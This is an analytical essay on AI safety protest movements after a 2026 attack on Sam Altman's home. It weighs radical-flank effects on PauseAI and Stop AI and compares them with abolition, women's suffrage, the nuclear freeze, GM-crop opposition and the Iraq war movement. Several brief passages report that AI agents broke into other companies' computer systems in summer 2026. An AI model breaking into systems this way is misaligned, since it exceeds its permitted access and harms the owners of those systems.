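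AI safety groups immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The same day, Future of Life Institute president Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing hurts a cause more.

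Others replied that the industry had used the same language. Casey Newton's Platformer column *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman said superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023, Altman also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that calls for calm sound hollow from a company that lobbied against SB 1047 and tried to weaken the EU's AI Act.

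This reply shows that the accusers were inconsistent, but it does not refute their accusation. If talk of extinction can push a disturbed person towards violence, it may do so whether it comes from Altman or Yudkowsky.

### Leicht's condition

Leicht had predicted in 2025 that protesters would damage expert advocates. He accepted research suggesting that vocal activists can help moderates, but only if people see the moderates as clearly distinct and nobody can link the two. He thought AI safety was very unlikely to meet these conditions. Most people don't know the field, so protests would form their first impression of it, and opponents would blame every misstep on the whole community. Shared funding would make the link easy to show. Leicht added that officials in the Trump administration were already tracking where AI safety money went.

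Some of the links he worried about are real. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman, and it also pays for policy work and journalism about AI. Elmore and Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK both came from the effective altruism and AI safety communities. Stuart Russell, one of the field's most respected experts, gave the keynote at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament and was an expert witness at Kaufmyn's trial. An expert can give evidence without endorsing a defendant's tactics, but an opponent could easily present this as proof of a single network.

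The links are much weaker with people willing to break the law, where they would do the most harm. The known funding goes to PauseAI, which obeys the law and expelled the people who wanted to break it. Stop AI has heckled the community's events and criticised its best-known writer. The moderates also distanced themselves quickly, as the Austrian experiment suggests they should.

Distancing helps only if people notice it. Even Transformer, which specializes in covering this field, had to correct its guide to the protest groups a week after the OpenAI lockdown, because PauseAI's supporters had complained about the "anti-AI" label. The correction made clear that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI. Goldman's article on the attack carefully separates PauseAI from Stop AI, but still puts both under the heading of "anti-AI groups". General readers are unlikely to distinguish the groups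 any better. Violence also makes confusion more harmful to moderates, so a larger share of the public must be able to tell the groups apart before moderates can gain.

Elmore expects this to improve. She told Goldman that people still see AI as a single topic, but will find it harder "to paint [all of us] with one brush" as they learn more. Leicht could answer that opponents will try to keep people from telling the groups apart. Both could be right about different people, since a senator's staff may learn the differences long before most voters do.

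The accusations in April also relied on shared beliefs, a link that Leicht had not stressed. Krishnan called the attack the logical outcome of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and did not mention grants or shared staff. A moderate group can refuse a donation or dismiss an employee, but if it believes that AI could cause extinction, it shares that belief with Stop AI and apparently with the suspect. It could stop mentioning extinction, but then it would be hiding its main reason for existing. Separate funders would therefore have given AI safety groups little protection from this accusation.

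### Looking for an effect

Polls, donations, turnout and policy might each show whether the attack harmed the moderates. None of the available figures isolates its effect.

An NBC News poll that Angelo cited a week after the attack found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. The poll measured views of AI at one moment, not views of the people who campaign about it. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute still found that large majorities in both parties supported mandatory safety standards. Support for regulation had evidently not collapsed, but a drop of a few points can't be detected without March results for the same questions.

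PauseAI's finances don't show the attack's effect any more clearly. In June, its leaders wrote that their funds would run out in October, but the group had been short of money since it began. They also reported about 200 volunteer applications a month. A researcher would need the monthly figures from before April to tell whether the attack changed that number.

PauseAI's London march in November was probably larger than the one in February, so the attack evidently did not stop people from joining. But PauseAI might have lost some supporters over the attack and then gained more after the rogue AI agents of July and the researchers' warnings of September.

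Some moderates gained access to AI companies in 2026. OpenAI brought in Buck Shlegeris's Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic arranged outside reviews with METR. The companies needed outside experts because their models had broken into other people's computers, and they would have needed them even if Stop AI had never existed. These reviews are therefore weak evidence for the radical flank effect, although its supporters might expect such access after a year of blockades, threats and a firebombing.

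A large survey that happened to be under way on 10 April might still allow a better test, because researchers could compare people who answered in the days before the attack with similar people who answered just after it. The survey would need to have asked about trust in groups such as PauseAI or the Center for AI Safety, and many respondents would never have heard of either.

### Does peaceful protest channel anger?

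PauseAI argues that organisations like it make violence less likely. It says people who fear for their future will look for some way to act, and without peaceful movements they will act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said after the attack that nonviolent organising mattered even more because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

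Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, offers some historical support. He told Goldman that the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery. Wright (2026) makes a similar argument about the present in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. He notes that OpenAI's president had given $50 million to a super PAC that fights AI regulation, and sees no reason to blame the attack more on Yudkowsky's arguments than on the belief that rich people are blocking political change. If he is right, a protest group can channel anger only while its members think protest might work.

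The critics' case is also plausible, since someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence", though she acknowledged that Elmore has never advocated violence. Some people inside the community share part of this concern. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that arguments about such high stakes "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action". He thought it was wrong to blame the community for the attack, but he wanted it to work actively to prevent radicalisation.

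The suspect's alleged writings fit the critics' account, since they were about extinction. His lawyer says he was experiencing psychosis, which complicates that account, because an ill person may seize on whatever frightening idea is in the news. Some violence over AI also happens without any talk of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". A research group at Princeton counted at least six cases in one year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policies or data centres.

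Attacks are too rare to show whether peaceful organisations reduce violence. Suppose that warnings about extinction cause an average of one attack a year, and that peaceful organisations cut this to one every two years. If attacks happen independently, the chance of a year with none would be 37% without the organisations and 61% with them. Several years of records could easily fail to show even this large a reduction. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found no clear trend in AI-related violence as of April. The number of attacks is also uncertain. Axios counts gunfire near Altman's home a few days after the first attack as a second one, while OpenAI, according to Platformer, called a shooting near the property unrelated.

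Both claims can be true, since warnings may frighten more people while organisations reduce the share of frightened people who turn violent. If so, a group that issues warnings has a duty to offer people lawful ways to act as well. How a group talks about individuals also matters. Calling a named person a murderer, as the Stop AI protester did, gives listeners someone to blame. That seems more dangerous than saying "AI could kill everyone", which is a claim about the world that people can debate. A group can stop making such accusations without hiding anything it believes about AI.

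The two Stop AI cases show in more detail what organisations can do. Kirchner allegedly abandoned nonviolence even though he had helped to found a nonviolent group. But his colleagues knew him well enough to notice, and they stopped him from trying to buy weapons and alerted the police. Moreno-Gama was almost a stranger to both groups. He went quiet after Stop AI's members told him the rule against talking about violence, which protected the forum but left nobody there able to notice what he did next.

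## What earlier movements show

AI safety groups have campaigned in public for only about three years, so it is too early to know how their choices about allies and radicals will turn out. Older movements faced similar choices, and historians and sociologists have debated the results for decades. Of the five movements below, three won most of what they asked for, one won a weaker version, and one failed to stop a war.

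### The British campaign against slavery

The campaign began among the Quakers, a Protestant sect that had only about 20,000 members in Britain. They valued being different from their neighbours and turned against slavery partly for that reason. The historian Christopher Brown argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that Quakers who withdrew from slavery were at first reinforcing what it meant to be a Quaker. From 1761 British Quakers had to avoid slave trading, and in 1774 they agreed to expel members who persisted. Jones (1998) notes in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* that the sect lost members through this purge.

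In 1783 the Quakers began taking their case against the slave trade to outsiders. Two committees printed pamphlets, placed extracts from Montesquieu and Adam Smith in newspapers, and drew on a network of about 150 correspondents. The public paid little attention, which Gloucestershire County Council attributes to prejudice against religious dissenters. Four years later the Quakers joined with Anglicans to found the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Nine of its twelve founders were Quakers, but its best-known figures were Anglicans. Thomas Clarkson travelled the country to organise support, and William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament, where Quakers could not sit. Clarkson said he felt "nine parts in ten" a Quaker, but he was more useful politically as an Anglican.

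The founders also narrowed their demand to ending the slave trade, rejecting a proposal by fellow founder Granville Sharp to attack slavery itself. Parliament received about 100 petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1792. Ordinary residents could sign about half of the 1788 petitions and more than 80% of the 1792 petitions. Jones considers an estimate of 390,000 signatures in 1792 only slightly too high. The campaign still relied heavily on the old Quaker network, since about a third of the people who wrote to the Society with petitions were Quakers.

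Historians disagree about who was responsible for this growth. Seymour Drescher argued that radicals in Manchester pushed a cautious London lobby into popular politics. Oldfield (1992), in *The London Committee and mobilization of public opinion against the slave trade*, argues that the London Committee was central. The Committee distributed nearly 80,000 pamphlets, reports and letters in just over fifteen months, and Parliament had received petitions from ten other places before Manchester's arrived. Jones thinks this argument overlooks local abolitionists, who were often in closer touch with one another than with London.

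Association with radicals then nearly destroyed the campaign. Many supporters had boycotted sugar grown by enslaved people, a tactic that brought in women and people without a vote but also appealed to political radicals. In August 1791 enslaved people rebelled in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. In January 1793 French revolutionaries executed their king, and Britain was soon at war with France. Opponents could now present abolition as a revolutionary plot. The House of Commons had voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure and the movement collapsed. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807.

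Many abolitionists had expected slavery to decline once the slave trade ended. When it did not, they began a second campaign in the 1820s, against slavery itself. In 1831 a group called the Agency Committee hired travelling lecturers who had to accept that slavery was a crime before God and should end at once. One of its founders, George Stephen, later portrayed the committee as a revolt by young radicals against a timid leadership. He estimated that the number of local societies rose from 200 to 1,200 within a year. But Jones found that the older society had already dropped the words "mitigation and gradual" from its name in 1830, under pressure from local groups, so the moderates had moved towards the radical demand before the supposed revolt.

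At Christmas 1831 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled. About 540 of them died, compared with 14 white people. White colonists then destroyed missionaries' chapels, which brought British Methodists and Baptists firmly into the campaign. The rebellion helped the abolitionists, unlike the earlier one in Saint-Domingue, which had hurt them, largely because of how the colonists responded. Parliament passed an emancipation act in 1833 and paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation. The system of forced "apprenticeship" that replaced slavery ended in 1838.

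The best-known rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery as slavery became less useful to an industrial economy. Brown replies that the movement arose when the slave trade was at its height. He gives more weight to the American Revolution, which divided the British elite and gave each side a reason to blame the other for slavery. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that ideals alone were not enough and that abolition also had to seem useful to important people. If so, the campaigners depended on political conditions they had not created.

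The abolitionists were fighting a harm that millions of people had already suffered, and some of those people could describe it. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, published accounts that helped the cause. Even so, the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *British citizens campaign for the abolition of the slave trade, 1787-1807* lists the two men as "external allies", and Brown says that the leading abolitionists never really asked enslaved people what they wanted. AI safety campaigners have no such witnesses, because nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI.

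### Votes for women in Britain

Two organisations dominated the British campaign for women's suffrage before the First World War. The National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies (NUWSS), led by Millicent Fawcett, brought local groups together from 1897 and relied on petitions, meetings and lobbying. Emmeline Pankhurst started the Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) in 1903 because she thought these methods had failed. The NUWSS elected its leaders, while the Pankhursts ran the WSPU more like an army and forced out members who challenged them. The WSPU had its own colours and gave a brooch to women who had been to prison.

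By 1914 the NUWSS had more than 50,000 members. Some accounts give about 100,000, probably because they include people who signed a card of support without joining. The WSPU published no membership list, but historians usually put it at between 2,000 and 5,000. The radical flank was therefore at most about a tenth the size of the moderate organisation, though it received much of the press coverage.

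At first the two organisations seemed to help each other. The WSPU's militants heckled ministers and went to prison for it, and in 1906 Fawcett said they had done more in twelve months to make the vote a practical issue than her own side had done in twelve years. The NUWSS then grew quickly, but its leaders began to condemn the WSPU as it turned to breaking windows and later to arson and bombs.

The effect of these tactics on Parliament is hard to isolate. In May 1911 a bill to give some women the vote passed a second reading in the Commons by 255 votes to 88. A similar bill lost by 14 votes in March 1912, a few weeks after WSPU members had smashed shop windows across central London. Some members of Parliament blamed the window-smashing for the defeat. But Irish nationalists also had reason to oppose the bill, fearing it would delay Irish self-government, and a coal strike kept several Labour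 members away.

The NUWSS responded by raising money for Labour candidates, because Labour was the only large party committed to women's suffrage. The alliance was awkward for a non-party organisation, and some Liberal women left. The historian Sandra Holton considers the alliance one of the movement's most important achievements. Martin Pugh argues that suffragists had already won most of the argument and that militancy hindered them. June Purvis gives the militant WSPU much more credit for forcing politicians to deal with the issue.

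In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. The war may explain the timing of the 1918 change better than either organisation does. Parliament had to change the electoral law anyway, because many soldiers had lost their right to vote by moving away from home. The militants had also stopped their campaign in 1914, so politicians could agree to women's suffrage without seeming to give in to bombings. Purvis's side can reply that ministers feared the bombings would resume.

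The public had a different word for each group. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* began calling the militants "suffragettes", while the law-abiding campaigners remained "suffragists". The public has no similar pair of words to distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI. Women also shared a grievance that each could see in her own life, and they would know when they had won.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, wrote a short proposal for a freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and each would be able to check that the other had stopped. American peace groups had needed technical arguments to campaign against particular missiles and bombers, but anyone could understand a freeze.

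Arms control specialists and pacifists formed the campaign's core, but supporters did not have to identify with either group. Doctors' groups, churches and town meetings endorsed the proposal. On 12 June 1982 about a million people filled Central Park and the surrounding streets in New York, and voters in nine states approved freeze referendums that year. The campaign also had a radical flank. Two days after the rally, police arrested more than 1,600 people who were blockading the United Nations missions of countries with nuclear weapons. There is little sign that the blockade damaged the freeze campaign, perhaps because the rally was much bigger news.

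The freeze then moved into party politics. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149, but its supporters had accepted amendments that would let the freeze lapse if arms reductions did not follow. The resolution was not binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the new MX missile, so a representative could vote for both. The Senate set the resolution aside. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported a freeze and lost 49 states. The political scientist David Meyer, who wrote a history of the campaign, describes how established politicians adopted its language and weakened its demands. This resembles Leicht's warning that legislators can satisfy a movement with a law that achieves little.

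The campaign may still have changed what President Reagan wanted. He had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he later told the protesters he was on their side. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty banning a whole class of missiles. However, Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up rather than the campaign.

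PauseAI's demand is very similar to Forsberg's, since both are short, mutual and dependent on verification. But the freeze would have required two governments to stop something they were doing themselves, and they could count many of each other's missiles by satellite. A pause would require governments to restrain private companies and to check on research that is much less visible.

### European opposition to genetically modified crops

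Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. In the mid-1980s most people had not heard of the technology. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and shipments of GM soya arrived from America later that year. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland presented Dolly, a cloned sheep. Mad cow disease and Dolly made people more suspicious of experts who said that food and genetics were under control, though neither had anything to do with GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

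The environmentalists' allies had their own reasons to object. Consumer groups wanted labels and a choice. Small farmers in France did not want to depend on foreign seed companies, and some religious groups thought scientists were interfering with creation. These allies could disagree about what farming should look like because they only had to oppose the same product.

Some activists destroyed GM crops, and the moderates did not disown them. Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace in Britain, helped destroy a field of GM maize in 1999, and a jury acquitted him and 27 others the following year. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The damage made trials more expensive, but companies also had less reason to test crops they might not be able to sell.

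Iceland, a British supermarket chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and its competitors followed. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no new GM crop until 2004. Europe still grows less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

European policy did not follow the scientific evidence on food safety. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about human health in 2016. The evidence on wildlife was more mixed. In British trials published in 2003, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape supported less wildlife than conventional fields because of the weedkillers farmers used with the GM crops. Fields of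 GM maize supported more wildlife than conventional maize. The campaigners had a reasonable case for caution about some crops, but they helped create a general resistance to GM crops that later evidence did little to change.

The sociologist Rachel Schurman emphasises the industry's weaknesses as well as the activists' strengths. GM ingredients offered shoppers almost no benefit, supermarkets were competing for nervous customers, and the European Union's rules let a few governments block approvals for the whole bloc. AI campaigners would find it harder to apply pressure through retailers, because many people choose to use AI and find it useful. Geography is an even bigger difference, because Europeans could keep GM crops out of their own fields while Americans went on planting them, but a pause in Europe alone would do little to protect Europeans from an AI system built in California.

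### The American movement against the Iraq war

Millions of people around the world marched in February 2003 against the planned invasion of Iraq. The American movement continued for years after the invasion, and its largest coalition, United for Peace and Justice, had more than a thousand member groups. The movement's radical flank was a rival coalition called ANSWER, whose leaders came from small Marxist parties. ANSWER held legal marches, so it was more radical in its demands than in its tactics. United for Peace and Justice stopped working with ANSWER in 2005.

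The sociologist Fabio Rojas and the political scientist Michael Heaney surveyed demonstrators at antiwar protests about their politics. Their 2011 article used 5,398 of these surveys, and they expanded on it in *Party in the Street* (2015). Many protesters identified both as opponents of the war and as Democrats. While George W. Bush was president and Republicans controlled Congress, both identities led people to protest. The two began to conflict after Democrats won Congress in November 2006 and then voted to continue funding the war. Once Barack Obama took office in 2009, marching against the war meant marching against a Democratic president.

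For many people the party identity was stronger. Democrats made up roughly a fifth of demonstrators for much of 2009, well below their earlier share. They did not return in large numbers when Obama sent tens of thousands more troops to Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas found that the remaining coalitions were smaller and more radical. The average protester could have become more radical without anyone changing their mind, just as the average estimate of AI risk can rise when sceptics leave.

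Other explanations are possible. American deaths in Iraq fell by about two thirds between 2007 and 2008, and the financial crisis gave people something else to worry about. Many Democrats may simply have trusted Obama to end the war. But people are more likely to trust a president from their own party, so this explanation is hard to separate from Heaney and Rojas's. The movement failed to prevent the invasion, although it may have helped Democrats in the 2006 elections and helped Obama, an early opponent of the war, win his party's nomination. The last American troops left Iraq in 2011, on a timetable Bush had agreed to.

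Opinion on AI did not divide by party in June 2026 polling, so AI safety groups are not yet in the same position. But some of their newest allies have strong ties to one side. Humans First recruits conservatives, and the groups behind the October walkout were mostly on the left. If a Democratic president signed a modest AI law in 2029, some of the walkout's supporters might consider the problem solved. A Republican president could have the same effect on members of Humans First. People who care more about AI than about either party would be more likely to stay involved.

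### Comparing the five cases

| Movement | Core group | Wider coalition | Radical flank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Quakers, with a strong identity | Anglicans, Methodists, Baptists, local petitioners | Political radicals and immediatists; separately, rebellions by enslaved people | Trade ended in 1807, apprenticeship in 1838 |
| Women's suffrage | Suffrage societies | Labour Party | WSPU, from heckling to bombs | Partial vote in 1918, equal vote in 1928 |
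| Nuclear freeze | Arms control specialists and pacifists | Churches, doctors, towns | Blockades | Weakened House resolution, possible influence on Reagan |
| GM crops | Environmental groups | Consumers, farmers, religious groups | Crop destruction | No new EU approvals until 2004 |
| Iraq war | Peace groups | Many Democrats | ANSWER | Invasion went ahead and the movement shrank |

A strong identity seems to have helped movements survive defeat. Quakers were active in every abolition campaign from the 1780s to 1838, including those that followed the collapse of 1793. The nuclear freeze and antiwar movements grew much faster because they asked less of their supporters, but many soon left or followed their party. The Quakers were strict with one another without requiring other abolitionists to become Quakers. An AI safety community that wants to keep its culture and still find allies could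 likewise be strict with its own members without requiring allies to join.

All five movements had broad coalitions, so breadth alone cannot explain why some did better than others. The aim the partners had to agree on may matter more. Opponents of GM crops only had to block the crops, and a few governments could do that. The freeze campaign needed two superpowers to sign an agreement. A global pause on AI is more like the freeze in this respect.

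The effects of radicals varied even within a single movement. Early militancy probably helped the suffragists, but later militancy may have hurt them. Similarly, one rebellion by enslaved people helped the abolitionists and another hurt them. The authorities' response explains part of the difference. Colonists who burned chapels in Jamaica made the abolitionists look reasonable, much as attacks on peaceful marchers later helped the American civil rights movement.

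### The selection problem

These comparisons have a serious weakness, because people mostly remember movements that won. The Chartists, who campaigned for votes for working men in nineteenth-century Britain, also had a mass following, a moderate wing and a wing prepared to use force. Their 1842 petition had more than three million signatures, several times as many as the abolitionists collected in 1792, but the Commons refused to hear the petitioners. Parliament eventually met most of the Chartists' demands, but only after their movement had died. Someone who studied only abolition could easily overestimate what a large petition can achieve.

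An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 movements succeed, and that 40 of the 50 had broad coalitions. A researcher who looks only at the winners will find that 80% of them were broad. But the value of breadth depends on the 950 losers:

| Share of losing movements with broad coalitions | Success rate of broad movements | Success rate of narrow movements |
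|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |

The winners look the same in both rows, but breadth makes no difference to success in the first, while in the second broad movements succeed more than five times as often as narrow ones.

A fair study of what makes movements succeed has to choose them without regard to whether they won. The sociologist William Gamson tried this in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), with 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. Groups that tried to remove their opponents from power almost never succeeded. Groups that used violence did better than average, but Gamson thought violence was more often a result of strength than a cause of it. He also found that well-organised groups did better. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and disagreed, arguing that organisation mattered much less than whether a national crisis occurred.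 None of Gamson's groups was trying to stop a technology that might kill everyone, so the findings may not carry over to AI safety.

Advocates add a second selection effect when they choose which famous movement to cite. In one online debate about PauseAI, a critic cited environmentalism as a movement that might have done more harm than good. A defender replied with the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the civil rights movement and Gay Pride, and admitted that the two could play "reference class tennis" all day.

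### How AI safety writers use these histories

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK has cited British abolition as a precedent, telling Transformer that the movement was "very successful, very quickly, in changing the minds of the public", even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and ending it was extremely costly. Transformer replied that abolishing the slave trade took two decades and abolishing slavery another three, which would be too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. The history supports both points. The abolitionists won mass support within five years of founding their Society, but Parliament took fifteen more years to ban the trade. Campaigners who can persuade the public quickly may still have to wait for a political opening.

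Holly Elmore has used American slavery to criticise people close to her own side, who worry about AI but work with the companies that build it. In *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists* (2025), she imagines an effective altruist in 1858 who refuses to oppose a slaveholding uncle and wants a job running a plantation. Forum readers heavily downvoted the post. One objected that slavery caused real and visible suffering, while an AI catastrophe may never happen. Another, Eric Neyman, thought most effective altruists would have opposed slavery, but distinguished this from making personal sacrifices to end it.

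A third reader, Ben West, pointed to the New York Manumission Society, which promoted gradual emancipation even though more than half of its members owned slaves. Elmore replied that this was like voluntary safety commitments, which leave reform to the people responsible for the harm. The British case partly supports her, because the Quakers expelled members who traded in slaves. But British supporters of immediate abolition won over the main gradualist society instead of just denouncing it. The analogy also works only for someone who already accepts the disputed claim that helping to build advanced AI is seriously wrong.

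Charlie Harrison made a more systematic attempt in 2023, in response to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman had argued that useful technologies almost always spread and that trying to hold AI back would fail, comparing AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Harrison thought it more useful to look at technologies that had similar commercial and strategic backing and caused similar fears. He examined protests against nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, GM crops, ozone-damaging chemicals, and experiments in reflecting sunlight away from Earth.

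For each case he estimated how much the protests had raised the chance of the outcome. His ranges, in percentage points, included:

- 30 to 50 for Europe's moratorium on GM crops;
- 20 to 40 for Reagan's move towards arms control, but only 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed;
- 10 to 30 for Germany's decision to give up nuclear power.

Harrison reported that he spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases, so his ranges are informed guesses. He also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. He looked for technologies that societies had restrained and that had attracted protests. This is a fair way to answer Suleyman, because a few good counterexamples can show that restraint is possible. But it cannot show how often protest works, because protests that failed to stop a technology were much less likely to be included.

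Some of Harrison's comparisons are also out of date. In 2023 he thought AI companies were probably spending less on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had, and he named the lack of political allies as the main obstacle to a pause. Since then, the AI industry's backers have set up super PACs, and campaigners have found allies in Congress for a temporary pause. He also argued that a shocking event could turn the public against a technology without being a catastrophe, as Dolly the sheep and mad cow disease helped turn people against GM crops. The summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems are a better candidate for such an event than anything he could cite at the time.

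One reader of Harrison's work objected that AI was more like the railways, because no earlier protest movement had faced an industry with so much money and strategic importance. Harrison agreed that AI mattered more strategically but pointed out that some governments had also considered nuclear weapons essential. Another reader objected that several of the successful movements, such as those against GM crops and nuclear power, may have been wrong, but suggested learning from their tactics anyway. The AI safety community could do so, but if these tactics work even for mistaken movements, the community could not tell from their success whether it was right.

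PauseAI UK's plans rely on a growth forecast as well as on history. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and describes a hypothetical march of a million people in Westminster. At that rate, the 300 marchers of February 2026 would become about 730 by November, which fits reports of that month's march, but would not reach a million until the end of 2032. Miller's scenario reaches a million sooner because it assumes that a serious AI accident leads more people to protest. The nuclear freeze campaign grew from a short proposal to a crowd of a million in about two years without a comparable nuclear accident, largely because churches and peace groups brought their existing members. Many of PauseAI UK's members have never campaigned before, so the group has to recruit far more of its marchers itself.
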